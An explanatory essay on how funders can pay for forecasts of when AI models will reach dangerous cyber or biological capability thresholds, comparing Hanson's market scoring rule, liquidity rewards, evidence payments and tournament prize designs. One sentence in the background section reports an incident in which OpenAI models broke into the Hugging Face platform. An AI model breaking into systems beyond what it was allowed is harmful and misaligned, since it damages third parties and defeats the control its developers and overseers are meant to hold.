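# How to subsidize forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities: paying for information or for activity

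## What the funder is trying to buy

A forecast subsidy is money that an outsider, such as a foundation, government agency or AI company, puts into a prediction market or forecasting tournament, hoping to get a better forecast than the participants would have produced on their own. The forecasts discussed here are about when AI systems will gain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to break into well-defended computers by themselves or help a small group make a biological weapon. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to estimate these dates carefully and publish the results, which is the usual argument for a subsidy. But some ways of paying forecasters reward behaviour that looks like forecasting without improving the forecast.

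### Capability thresholds

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says extra safeguards are needed. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

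A model can meet OpenAI's top cyber threshold, "Critical", in either of two ways, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity and across many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only the goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the next threshold down, "High", until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

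Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and to use it. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred experts in the world. At the lower threshold, Anthropic maintains protections, including automated filters on dangerous requests and controls on who may bypass them. At the higher one, it extends protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses.

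These are prose descriptions, and no single test score determines whether a model fits them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the decision as a holistic judgment based on all the available evidence, and adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as fitting one of the descriptions because it could not rule out that it did.

Events in the summer of 2026 show why somebody might pay to know in advance when a model will cross a capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It immediately paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*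 (2026) described a two-week halt to part of the training of its newest models, a continuing hold on its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The threshold was not the only reason for these measures, since the company was also responding to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Still, a developer with six months' notice could have built much of the new security and monitoring on an ordinary schedule.

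Other people would use the date too. The teams that maintain browsers and operating systems would want to find their own flaws before attackers get a model of this kind. Regulators have begun to ask for such forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a European Commission taskforce discussing how companies should estimate when AI systems will reach higher levels of capability, and whether to combine those estimates into one for the whole industry.

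### A question to work with

A threshold question is a forecasting question about whether or when an AI system will cross a capability threshold. The running example is "Will a named developer announce before 1 January 2028 that a model has reached its top cyber threshold?"

Google is a better choice for the named developer than OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI is ruled out because it declared on 1 September 2026 that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and Anthropic fits poorly because its policy's table of thresholds has no entry for cyber. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single "critical capability level" for cyber, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas, a site that excerpts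 and analyses company documents, quotes Google as saying that its Gemini 3.1 Pro model is past the alert threshold but still below the critical level. Anyone opening the question for real money would first check what Google has published about its later models.

The starting forecast is 20%. That figure is a stipulation to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody's estimate.

The question is about an announcement because outsiders can see an announcement but not the capability. A question's resolution is the decision, under rules written beforehand, on how it came out. Announcements can come in stages. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra met the threshold, and the resolution of a question that closed in between would have depended on which statement counted. The thresholds can also change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging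 Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already redrafting the framework under which it was assessing Astra.

### From opinions to a probability

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that is worth $1 if the announcement comes in time and nothing if it does not. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) describe the basic logic in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*. A trader who thinks the chance is *p* expects to profit by buying below *p* dollars and selling above it. For example, a trader who puts the chance at 35% and sees a price of 20 cents expects to make 15 cents on each contract. Buying pushes the price up until nobody with money left thinks it is too low. Observers then read the price as the traders' collective estimate.

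Large exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi keep an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy is at 18 cents and the best offer to sell is at 22, the gap between them is the spread, and readers usually take the midpoint, 20 cents, to mean a 20% probability. On an obscure question, the order book may be nearly empty. Chen and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since traders stay away when there is nobody to trade with, and their absence keeps others away. A market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and sell, avoids this problem. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker with a fixed limit on its losses, so a funder can know the most it could lose before spending anything.

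Entrants in a forecasting tournament don't trade. Each submits a probability and can usually revise it as news comes in. The organiser combines the entries into one public forecast, often by taking the median. If five people enter 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the median is 20%, while the 60% entry pulls the average up to 27%. After the question resolves, the organiser scores everyone's forecasts.

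### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the developer makes the announcement and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the event happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it doesn't.

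Both are proper scoring rules, meaning forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 10% or 30% instead raises the expected score to 0.17, which is worse.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecast near 0% or 100% turns out to be wrong. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) by the head of FutureSearch, a start-up that sells AI forecasting, describes one such miss. In late 2021 Kalshi ran a market on whether German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in a given week. The price was 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did pass 35,000. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94 and a logarithmic score of −3.51. At a price of 0.1%, the Brier score would have been only slightly worse, at just under 1.00,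 but the logarithmic score would have fallen to −6.91. Dangerous capabilities often look improbable until shortly before they arrive, so a funder has to decide how much the difference between 3% and 0.1% matters.

### Three acts a funder can pay for

A scoring-rule subsidy pays people for improving the public forecast. If someone moves the forecast from 20% to 35%, their payment once the question resolves depends on how much closer the new figure was to the result than the old one. They lose money if it was further away. The funder usually pays through an automated market maker, which it stocks with money it expects to lose to people who know more than the current price reflects.

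A liquidity reward pays traders for posting offers. A trader offers to buy at 19 cents and to sell at 21, leaves both offers in the order book, and collects the reward whether or not anyone trades on them. The payment doesn't depend on whether 20%, the probability implied by the midpoint of those prices, was a sensible estimate.

With a prize pool, the funder pays entrants for finishing high in a ranking. The organiser sets aside a fixed sum and, after the questions resolve, divides it among the entrants by rank or score. Each entrant's payment therefore depends on both their own accuracy and the other entrants' results.

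### Information gain and empty activity

The funder is trying to buy information gain, which is how much more accurate the public forecast is than it would have been without the subsidy. Subsidized trades, forecasts or comments that bring no information gain are empty activity.

That definition's comparison with an unsubsidized forecast is awkward but necessary. Suppose a subsidized market gives a 90% chance to an announcement that then happens. Its Brier score is 0.01, which looks excellent, but if an unpaid crowd would also have given 90%, the funder bought nothing. Comparing forecasts from before and after the subsidy doesn't solve this problem, because news also changes forecasts. For example, any forecast about OpenAI's top cyber threshold would have jumped on 7 August 2026, with or without a subsidy, because the company put out a statement.

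A single question also cannot show whether the money improved the forecast. Say the forecast would have been 20% without the money and is 35% with it. If the answer turns out to be yes, the Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.42. If the answer is no, it worsens from 0.04 to 0.12. If 35% was exactly the right probability, the money improved the expected score by 0.0225, but the funder would still see a worse score 65% of the time. With gains of that size, it would take about 160 independent questions for the average improvement to be two standard errors above zero. The funder therefore needs many questions, with some left unsubsidized for comparison, ideally chosen at random.

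Platforms more often report quantities that are easy to count, most often trading volume, and some evidence links it to accuracy. The *Asterisk* essay compares volume with accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket between January 2024 and early March 2026. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant link. The running question has more than a year to go, so it belongs with the longer markets.

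That is weaker support for buying volume than it first appears. The essay's figures show that busy, long-running markets were more accurate, but not that adding trades to a quiet market would improve its accuracy. Heavily covered topics attract money and also give forecasters more information. A subsidy may attract a different kind of trading. For example, two accounts that pass 10,000 contracts back and forth at 20 cents add $2,000 to the volume with every pass and leave the forecast at 20%. Traders call this wash trading, which means trading with oneself or with partners to inflate volume.

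The number of forecasters has the same weakness. If 500 people join a tournament for a chance at a prize and copy the forecast already displayed, the median doesn't change. High trading volume also doesn't imply many traders. *Asterisk* suggests that some busy markets consist of a few people wagering thousands of dollars each, as one possible reason the link is missing in shorter markets.

Narrow spreads are the hardest of these measures to dismiss, because they help informed traders. Offers to buy at 10 cents and sell at 30 have the same midpoint as offers to buy at 19 and sell at 21, so the published forecast is 20% either way. But a trader who thinks the probability is 35% expects to make 5 cents a contract by buying at 30, and 14 cents by buying at 21. The narrower spread might make a week of reading technical reports worthwhile. Until that trader buys, though, the funder is paying for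 two offers that leave the forecast at 20%, with no gain in accuracy.

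## Theory: paying for each improvement in the forecast

### Why somebody has to lose money

A trader who thinks an announcement has a 35% chance of happening might buy a contract for 21 cents that pays $1 if it does. If the trader is right, the seller loses 14 cents on average. A seller who considers what the buyer might know may decide not to sell.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned that suspicion into the no-trade theorem. They assume that traders have already made any exchanges that suit their circumstances, such as buying insurance, and agree on how to interpret evidence. Each trader then learns something privately. Everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Under those conditions, nobody expects to gain from a trade, and traders who dislike risk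 refuse to trade.

In their example, two people each hold part of the evidence on a question with two possible answers. Each gives their own answer a two-thirds chance, so both seem happy to bet a dollar. But each can also work out what evidence would make the other refuse, and therefore what an acceptance would imply. Once both have reasoned this way, they would still bet only when the two answers are equally likely, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would turn that bet down.

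Sports exchanges avoid the problem because better-informed traders can profit from fans who bet for fun, but hardly anyone bets for fun on whether an AI model will reach a cyber capability threshold.

The cost of research makes the problem worse. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modelled an asset whose value traders can partly learn by paying a fixed cost. The traders who pay buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high, so the price comes to reflect what they know and everyone else can learn from it for free. If the price revealed everything they had learned, nobody would pay for research. But then the price would reveal nothing, and a single trader could profit by paying. Research survives in the model only because random swings in supply also move the price, which keeps other traders from inferring exactly what the informed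 traders know.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's worked example, paying people to trade at random does not improve the forecast, so long as some of the traders, but not all, already do the research. The random trades lead more traders to do the research, but only enough to keep the price as informative as it was before. Cheaper or better research does make the price more informative.

A subsidy can fund a market maker that expects to lose money. Chen and Pennock (2007) explain in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that traders as a group can then expect to gain, so they no longer have a reason to refuse to trade. The paper treats the market maker's loss as the cost of gathering information. The funder still has to make sure that the money goes to people who contribute information.

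### Hanson's market scoring rule

A funder could pay a forecaster *b* dollars times their logarithmic score, plus a flat fee to keep the total positive. The score is proper, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. But paying ten forecasters this way costs ten times as much, even if nine of them copy the first.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, avoids this by having each forecaster buy out the one before. Anyone can replace the current forecast at any time. They receive the score of the new forecast and pay the score of the old one. Someone who moves the forecast from *r* to *p* therefore receives:

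- *b* × ln(*p* / *r*) if the announcement comes in time
- *b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*)) if it does not

A negative figure is a loss. Traders can't change the old score, so subtracting it leaves their incentive to be honest intact.

In the running question, the forecast starts at 20% and *b* = $1,000. A trader who moves it to 35% gains 1,000 × ln(0.35/0.20) = $560 if the announcement comes and loses $208 if it doesn't. If 35% is the right probability, the expected profit is 0.35 × $560 − 0.65 × $208 = $61. If 20% was right all along, the same move has an expected loss of $54, so trading just to move the forecast loses money on average.

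For a trader who moves the forecast to the right probability, the expected profit is always *b* times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability estimates are:

*p* × ln(*p* / *r*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*))

For a move from 20% to 35%, this comes to 0.061. Large corrections earn disproportionately more than small ones. At *b* = $1,000, the expected profit is $7 for rightly moving the forecast from 20% to 25% and $223 for rightly moving it from 20% to 50%.

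Operators usually run the rule as a program that sells contracts. The price of the next contract depends on *q*, the number of yes contracts the program has sold, minus any it has bought back:

price = e^(*q*/*b*) / (1 + e^(*q*/*b*))

*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) gives this formula for a market that opens at 50%, where *q* is zero. To open at 20% with *b* = $1,000, the operator sets *q* to −1,386. To bring the price to 35 cents, the trader has to buy 767 contracts. The price rises as the trader buys, so the contracts cost 27 cents on average and $208 in total. If the announcement comes, they pay out $767, a profit of about $560. The gains and losses are the same as before, but the trader now pays in advance, so the operator never has to collect a debt.

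The parameter *b* sets the market's liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. At *b* = $10,000, a trader would have to buy 7,670 contracts and risk $2,080 to move the price from 20 to 35 cents.

### What the funder can lose, and why wash trading earns nothing

Suppose one trader moves the forecast from 20% to 35% and another then moves it to 60%. The market maker pays the score at 35% to the first trader and collects it from the second, so it cancels out. The total cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people traded in between.

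The funder loses the most if traders push the forecast to 100% and the announcement comes. The loss is then 1,000 × ln(1/0.20) = $1,609. If the announcement never comes, the funder can lose at most $223.

Opening the market at 50% would cut the funder's worst-case loss to $693. But if the funder already believed 20%, the first trader could expect to make $193 by moving the forecast from 50% to 20%, which would tell the funder nothing new. Hanson shows that a funder minimises its expected payments by opening the market at its own best estimate.

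Wash trading earns nothing because of the same cancellation. Someone who moves the forecast from 20% to 35% and back again gains $560 and then loses $560 if the announcement comes. If it doesn't, they lose $208 and then gain $208. Splitting a move between accounts doesn't help either. If one account moves the forecast from 20% to 27% and another moves it from 27% to 35%, together they earn what a single account would have earned for the whole move.

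The rule also works when there is almost nobody to trade with. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes it as acting like a simple scoring rule in a thin market and like an automated market maker in a busy one. A lone expert on an obscure threshold question can state a view and get paid for it.

### How large the subsidy has to be

An expected profit of $61 won't pay for much research. Suppose a trader spends $500 in time and fees reading the technical reports, running some tests and talking to specialists. Moving the forecast from 20% to 35% covers that cost only if *b* is at least about $8,200, which raises the funder's maximum loss to about $13,200. This calculation leaves out the cost to traders of locking up their money until the question resolves.

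It is also too simple, because traders have to decide whether to do the research before they know what they will find. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023), which is mainly about how the brain interprets ambiguous images, gives the general formula. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected reward for a piece of information is proportional to its mutual information with the outcome, which is the relative entropy averaged over everything the trader might learn.

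Suppose the research has a one-in-three chance of showing that the right figure is 35% and a two-in-three chance of showing that it is 12.5%. Weighted by their chances, these results average to 20%, as they should if 20% was a fair starting forecast. Finding 12.5% is worth about $20 at *b* = $1,000, so the research as a whole is worth about $33. To cover a cost of $500, *b* now has to be about $15,000, which makes the maximum loss about $24,100. Research that was equally likely to end at 35% or 5% would be worth $77 at *b* = $1,000, so a smaller subsidy would cover the cost.

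Forecasts of rare events cost much more to subsidize. Suppose the forecast starts at 3% and a trader finds that the right figure is 6%, so the danger is twice as likely as the public thought. At *b* = $1,000, the trader expects to make only $12 by correcting the forecast. To raise that to $500, the funder would have to accept a maximum loss of about $145,000.

Other payment rules can cover the cost of the same research with less money at risk. For example, the funder could offer to buy or sell a fixed number of contracts at 20 cents each. A trader who puts the probability at 35% after doing the research would buy them all and expect to make 15 cents on each, while one who puts it at 12.5% would sell and expect to make 7.5 cents on each. Given the one-in-three and two-in-three chances above, the trader can expect the research to earn an average of 10 cents a contract, so an offer of 5,000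 contracts covers its $500 cost. The funder can lose at most $4,000, compared with $24,100 under the logarithmic rule.

The disadvantage is that the trader buys all 5,000 contracts whether the research points to 35% or 60%, so the funder learns only that the estimate is above 20%. Hanson's rule costs more partly because it also pays traders to reveal how far above 20% their estimate is.

Choosing *b* is also awkward because it determines the maximum loss, the market's liquidity and how quickly the price reacts to news. Brahma and colleagues report that people regard setting it well as "something of a 'black art'". A small *b* limits the loss but lets ordinary trades move the price a lot. If traders continue to disagree, the price then doesn't settle, and readers struggle to tell what probability it implies.

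Changing the formula doesn't remove the conflict between liquidity and loss. Chen and Pennock found that, for a fixed maximum loss, no market maker of this kind can be more liquid than another at every price. Some designs make it easier to trade near 50%, and others near 0% or 100%. A funder who expects the price on a threshold question to stay at 3% for years might prefer a design that is more liquid near 0% and 100%.

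### Paying for speed

The market maker pays for any move toward the right answer, including one that takes no research. Suppose nobody has traded on the running question, so the forecast is still 20% when the developer publishes its announcement. The first person to read it moves the forecast to 99% and collects about $1,600 at *b* = $1,000, almost the whole subsidy, even though everyone else could have learned the same thing from the announcement a minute later.

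Raising *b* to pay for research also raises the reward for reacting quickly to news. In the table below, a researcher moves the forecast from 20% to 35%, and a fast reader moves it from 35% to 99% after the announcement.

| | *b* = $1,000 | *b* = $8,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's expected profit, if 35% is right | $61 | $500 |
| Researcher's profit if the announcement comes | $560 | $4,600 |
| Researcher's loss if it doesn't | $208 | $1,700 |
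| Fast reader's profit after the announcement | $1,040 | $8,500 |
| Most the funder can lose | $1,609 | $13,200 |

The researcher risks $1,700 for an expected profit that barely covers the cost of the work, while the fast reader makes $8,500 with almost no risk.

The funder can also work out the split in advance. If 20% is a fair starting forecast and the market stays open until the answer is certain, the funder should expect to pay out about $500 for every $1,000 of *b*. Researchers whose work moves the forecast to either 35% or 12.5% earn $33 of that, about 7%. If nobody else does any research, the other 93% goes to people who trade on public news, either the announcement or a deadline approaching without one. The size of the subsidy doesn't change these shares.

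This doesn't make the forecast worse, and a funder who wants an up-to-date probability on a web page may even be glad that somebody updates it within seconds. But a security team that wanted six months' warning gets nothing from the $8,500.

### Paying earlier, pausing, and paying for evidence

One remedy is to reduce *b* over time. The funder could open the running question at *b* = $8,200 and cut it to $1,000 after six months, without changing the current forecast. A researcher who moves the forecast to 35% in the first six months still expects to make $500. Someone who trades on an announcement after the cut makes $1,040 instead of $8,500.

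But if new evidence appears in the ninth month, a trader who spends $500 investigating it can expect to make back only a fraction of that. The forecast also becomes easier to manipulate for someone who wants to alarm or reassure the public. Moving it from 20% to 35% requires risking $208 after the cut, compared with $1,700 before. The schedule makes most sense for a funder who cares much more about early warning than about the forecast's accuracy in the final months.

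Another remedy is to stop trading around announcements. If a developer publishes test results on a known date, the operator can close the market the evening before. Unscheduled statements are harder to handle. OpenAI published its August 2026 statement about Astra the day after it reached its conclusion, and an automated trader could have acted on the text before anyone could halt trading. In such cases, the operator could cancel every trade made after the announcement's time stamp. The fast reader would then earn nothing, while the researcher's earlier contracts would still pay out.

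Cancelling trades is simple when the announcement settles the question, but harder when the news only changes the odds. Suppose the developer says it "cannot rule out" having reached the threshold, and this makes 80% the right forecast. The first person to move the price from 20% to 80% expects to make $832 at *b* = $1,000. The operator could save that money by pausing the market, resetting the forecast to 80% and reopening it, but it would then have to judge what the news implies, which is the job it was paying traders to do. The reset also exposes the funder to a further loss of up to $1,609, which it would owe if traders pushed the forecast down to zero and the announcement never came.

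A market maker can also reduce its losses by adjusting its prices in response to recent trades. Brahma and colleagues designed one that estimates the right price and how uncertain that estimate is. When recent trades look surprising, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, so the next informed trader gets a worse price. They tested it against Hanson's market maker in live trading, with people betting on a random walk shown on a screen. With liquidity held equal, the new design had steadier prices and lower expected losses, but unlike Hanson's, it has no fixed limit on how much it can lose.

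The funder can pay for the research itself as well as for the change in the forecast. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which traders can submit evidence along with their forecasts. As good evidence accumulates, *b* falls, and the reduction creates a payment for the person who supplied the evidence.

For instance, suppose a trader files a useful report on the running question, leaves the forecast at 20%, and the report reduces *b* from $1,000 to $900. Under the scoring-rule version of the design, the trader receives $161 if the announcement comes and $22 if it doesn't, or about $50 on average. They make money either way, which suits a specialist who knows something relevant but doesn't want to gamble. The funder's maximum loss is still $1,609, because the payment reduces what later traders can earn. Someone who moves the forecast to 99% after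 the announcement makes about $1,440 instead of $1,600.

The evidence payment is larger when the market is more uncertain, which is when new evidence is most useful. Paying for evidence also gives readers the reasons behind a forecast, not just the number. A security team might find a report on what a model still can't do more useful than a change in the forecast from 20% to 23%.

The weak point is deciding what counts as good evidence. Hossain and colleagues suggest having an AI model check each submission and give no credit for anything irrelevant, wrong or already on file. The payment then depends on the checker's opinion, so a fluent report with no bearing on the announcement could earn money without improving the forecast, which is the kind of empty activity the scoring rule was supposed to prevent. Hossain and colleagues also assume that traders already have their evidence and leave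 out the cost of finding it, so their results don't show that the payments would cover $500 of research.

In the version that sells contracts, the price depends on both *b* and the number of contracts sold, so filing evidence moves the forecast by changing *b*, even if nobody trades. If traders had brought the price down to 20% in a market that opened at 50%, cutting *b* from $1,000 to $900 would lower the price to about 18%, even if the report gave reasons to think an announcement was more likely.

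### When traders hold back what they know

Under a proper scoring rule, someone who trades only once expects to earn the most by reporting what they believe, but traders who can come back later may earn more by withholding information at first.

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which the public wants to know a number. Each clue to it is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount. Anyone who sees one clue of each kind can find the exact number by taking the midpoint. An expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and the number comes out on Wednesday.

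If the expert reveals the first clue on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that Monday's clue completes the pair and the public works out the answer for itself. If the expert says nothing, there is a 75% chance that the three clues include one of each kind by Tuesday, and the expert can then collect the reward for announcing the exact number. The logarithmic rule pays so well for an exact answer that the expert should stay silent on Sunday, which makes the public forecast worse for two days.

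Whether people hold back their information depends on how it combines with what others know, according to a result by Chen and Waggoner that Ban reports. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is public, so their owners hurry to trade first. They are complements if each is worth more once the other is public, so their owners wait for each other to trade.

On the running question, two people who have read the same benchmark results hold substitute information. Whoever trades second earns little, so both have a reason to trade quickly. A contractor who knows which attacks the developer's next test will cover and a researcher who knows which attacks the model can carry out hold information that is closer to complementary. Each would prefer to trade after the other, because the second trader can combine the two facts and earn the larger reward.

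The logarithmic rule does better here than one based on the Brier score. When traders' clues are independent of each other once the outcome is known, they count as substitutes under the logarithmic rule, and everyone does best by revealing them promptly. For clues that follow normal or lognormal distributions, Ban found that prompt honesty was the best strategy under the logarithmic rule as long as the clues were not too closely correlated. It was never the best strategy under the Brier rule for people who could forecast more than once.

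Ban proposes giving the same forecast a lower score the later it arrives. A steep enough penalty for waiting outweighs the gain from holding back. This works in almost every setting Ban examined, but not when the clues are perfectly correlated given the outcome, as in the Sunday-to-Wednesday example.

Patient traders may still reveal all their information by the end of trading. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) studies a small number of traders who each know part of the answer and plan ahead. For a large class of contracts, called separable, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information as trading nears its end. This result does not establish how long traders will wait. If two insiders withhold their information until December 2027, the forecast for the running question may become excellent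 too late for anyone to use it.

For other contracts, the price may never reflect what the traders know. Suppose, to adapt one of Ostrovsky's examples, that a model is good at attacking either browsers or operating systems, the developer's test covers one or the other, and the developer will announce that the model has reached the threshold only if the two match. All four combinations are equally likely. One trader knows what the model is good at, and another knows what the test covers. Together they know the answer, but each alone puts the chance of an announcement at 50%. Neither has a reason to move the price from 50%, so neither learns anything from watching the other, and a larger subsidy wouldn't help.

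Cheap research can break some of these deadlocks by letting a trader find the missing information. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) extends Ostrovsky's model by letting traders buy extra information before each trade. If a contract pays a different amount in every possible situation, sufficiently cheap research guarantees that the price ends up right, whoever is trading and whatever they knew at the start. The guarantee appears suddenly once the cost of research falls far enough, whereas the average of a poll of the same people improves gradually as the cost falls.

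A yes-or-no contract usually doesn't qualify, because it pays the same $1 in every situation that leads to a yes. When at least two situations lead to a yes and at least two lead to a no, as with most threshold questions, Galanis and Mikhalishchev found no such guarantee, however cheap the research. A contract that paid according to a numerical test score could avoid the problem, if the developer published a score and the funder cared about that score.

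These results also assume that traders can assign a probability to everything they don't know. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who have only vague beliefs and avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate. With such traders, even a separable contract can fail to reveal what they know, and the final price can depend on the market maker's opening price. They observed both effects in a prediction market experiment. A funder who opened the running question at 20% as a guess might therefore find the price still near 20% months later and mistake its own guess for the traders' opinion.

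## Theory: paying the winners of a tournament

With a prize pool, the funder knows the cost in advance. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that organizers outside laboratories seldom pay forecasters according to proper scores, partly because one large prize attracts more publicity and takes less administration than many small payments. But a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by misreporting, even when the ranking uses a proper score.

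### Why honest entrants lose

Suppose ten people enter a tournament that has only the running question, and the best Brier score takes the whole prize. All ten believe 20%. If they all report 20%, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If nine report 20% and one reports 0%, that person has an 80% chance of winning alone, because that is the chance that no announcement comes. If the announcement does come, that person finishes last, which pays nothing, the same as second place. Even reporting 100% would give that person a 20% chance of the whole prize, for an expected payout twice what each person gets when all ten are honest.

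The Brier score still penalizes the tenth person for lying, because saying 0% worsens their expected score from 0.16 to 0.20. The prize removes that penalty, because someone who loses badly is paid the same as someone who loses narrowly.

If everyone reasons this way, the ten entrants can settle with eight forecasting 0% and two forecasting 100%. Each then has a one-in-ten chance of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. An entrant who honestly forecasts 20% can't win, since someone at 0% or 100% is always closer to the result. The median forecast is 0%, although every entrant believes the probability is 20%.

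The average is still 20% in this example. Witkowski and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a simple average of gamed forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat simple averaging and can make use of honest reports.

Real contestants do play this way. In 2017 Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a contest on the US college basketball tournament. The winner built one model of the games and another of what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The organizer learns nothing about basketball from the effort spent on the second model.

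More questions make it harder to win with one extreme answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 rivals. The perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of the five answers. Distorting a single answer helped much less in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

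Luck can still decide the winner after 100 questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), by the mathematician David Aldous, considers a tournament with 300 entrants and 100 questions that are all coin flips. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25 (lower is better). A forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a worse expected total, 26, but still beats 25 about 16% of the time. With hundreds of imperfect forecasters, the winning total is around 23, and the winner may well be only the 100th or 200th best of them. A funder who gives extra weight to the winner's next forecast may be relying on someone who was lucky.

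### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report any number from 0% to 100%, so some false reports must do as well as the true one.

Their solution, called ELF, is a lottery with slightly unequal odds. For a single question with *n* entrants, it works as follows:

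1. The organizer gives each entrant a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score.
2. Everyone starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning.
3. The organizer takes each entrant's score, subtracts the average score of the others, divides the difference by *n* and adds the result to that entrant's chance.
4. The organizer draws the winner using those chances, which always add up to 100%.

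Entrants can't change each other's scores, so they can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, which they do by reporting honestly. In the ten-person example, an entrant who lies and says 0% has a 10.4% chance of winning if no announcement comes and a 6.4% chance if one does. That averages 9.6%, compared with 10% for honestly saying 20%.

The drawback is that entrants earn almost nothing for what they learn. Suppose one entrant's research shows that the right figure is 35%, while the other nine still report 20%. Reporting 35% raises the researcher's chance of winning from 10% to 10.2%, which is worth about $22 with a $10,000 prize. The prize would have to be about $222,000 to cover $500 of research. Hanson's market maker pays the same $500 with a maximum loss of about $13,200. No entrant's chance on one question can exceed 2/*n*, or 20% in a field of ten, even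 if they are certain and right while everyone else is certain and wrong.

If there are several questions, the organizer can hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, honesty is still the best strategy, and the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

The lottery may need far more questions than anyone could write to pick a winner close to the best. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, worked out how many are enough. For 100 entrants and a 95% chance of picking a winner whose average Brier score is within 0.1 of the best, their formulas give about 1,500 questions for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest, and about 440,000 for the lottery. These are upper limits on the number needed,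 but the lottery's worst-case requirement grows faster than the number of entrants, while the ordinary contest's grows only with the logarithm of that number.

As a compromise, Frongillo and colleagues propose drawing one winner at random at the end, with each forecaster's chance of winning rising steeply with their total score. If no single answer can change those chances much, forecasters do best by reporting something close to what they believe, and the contest needs about as few questions as an ordinary one.

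In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either design, which they attribute to the designs' randomness. In a reply to an early forum post by Lawsen and Sempere, however, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, reported trying lottery-style prizes. The developer called them "somewhat helpful" but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem.

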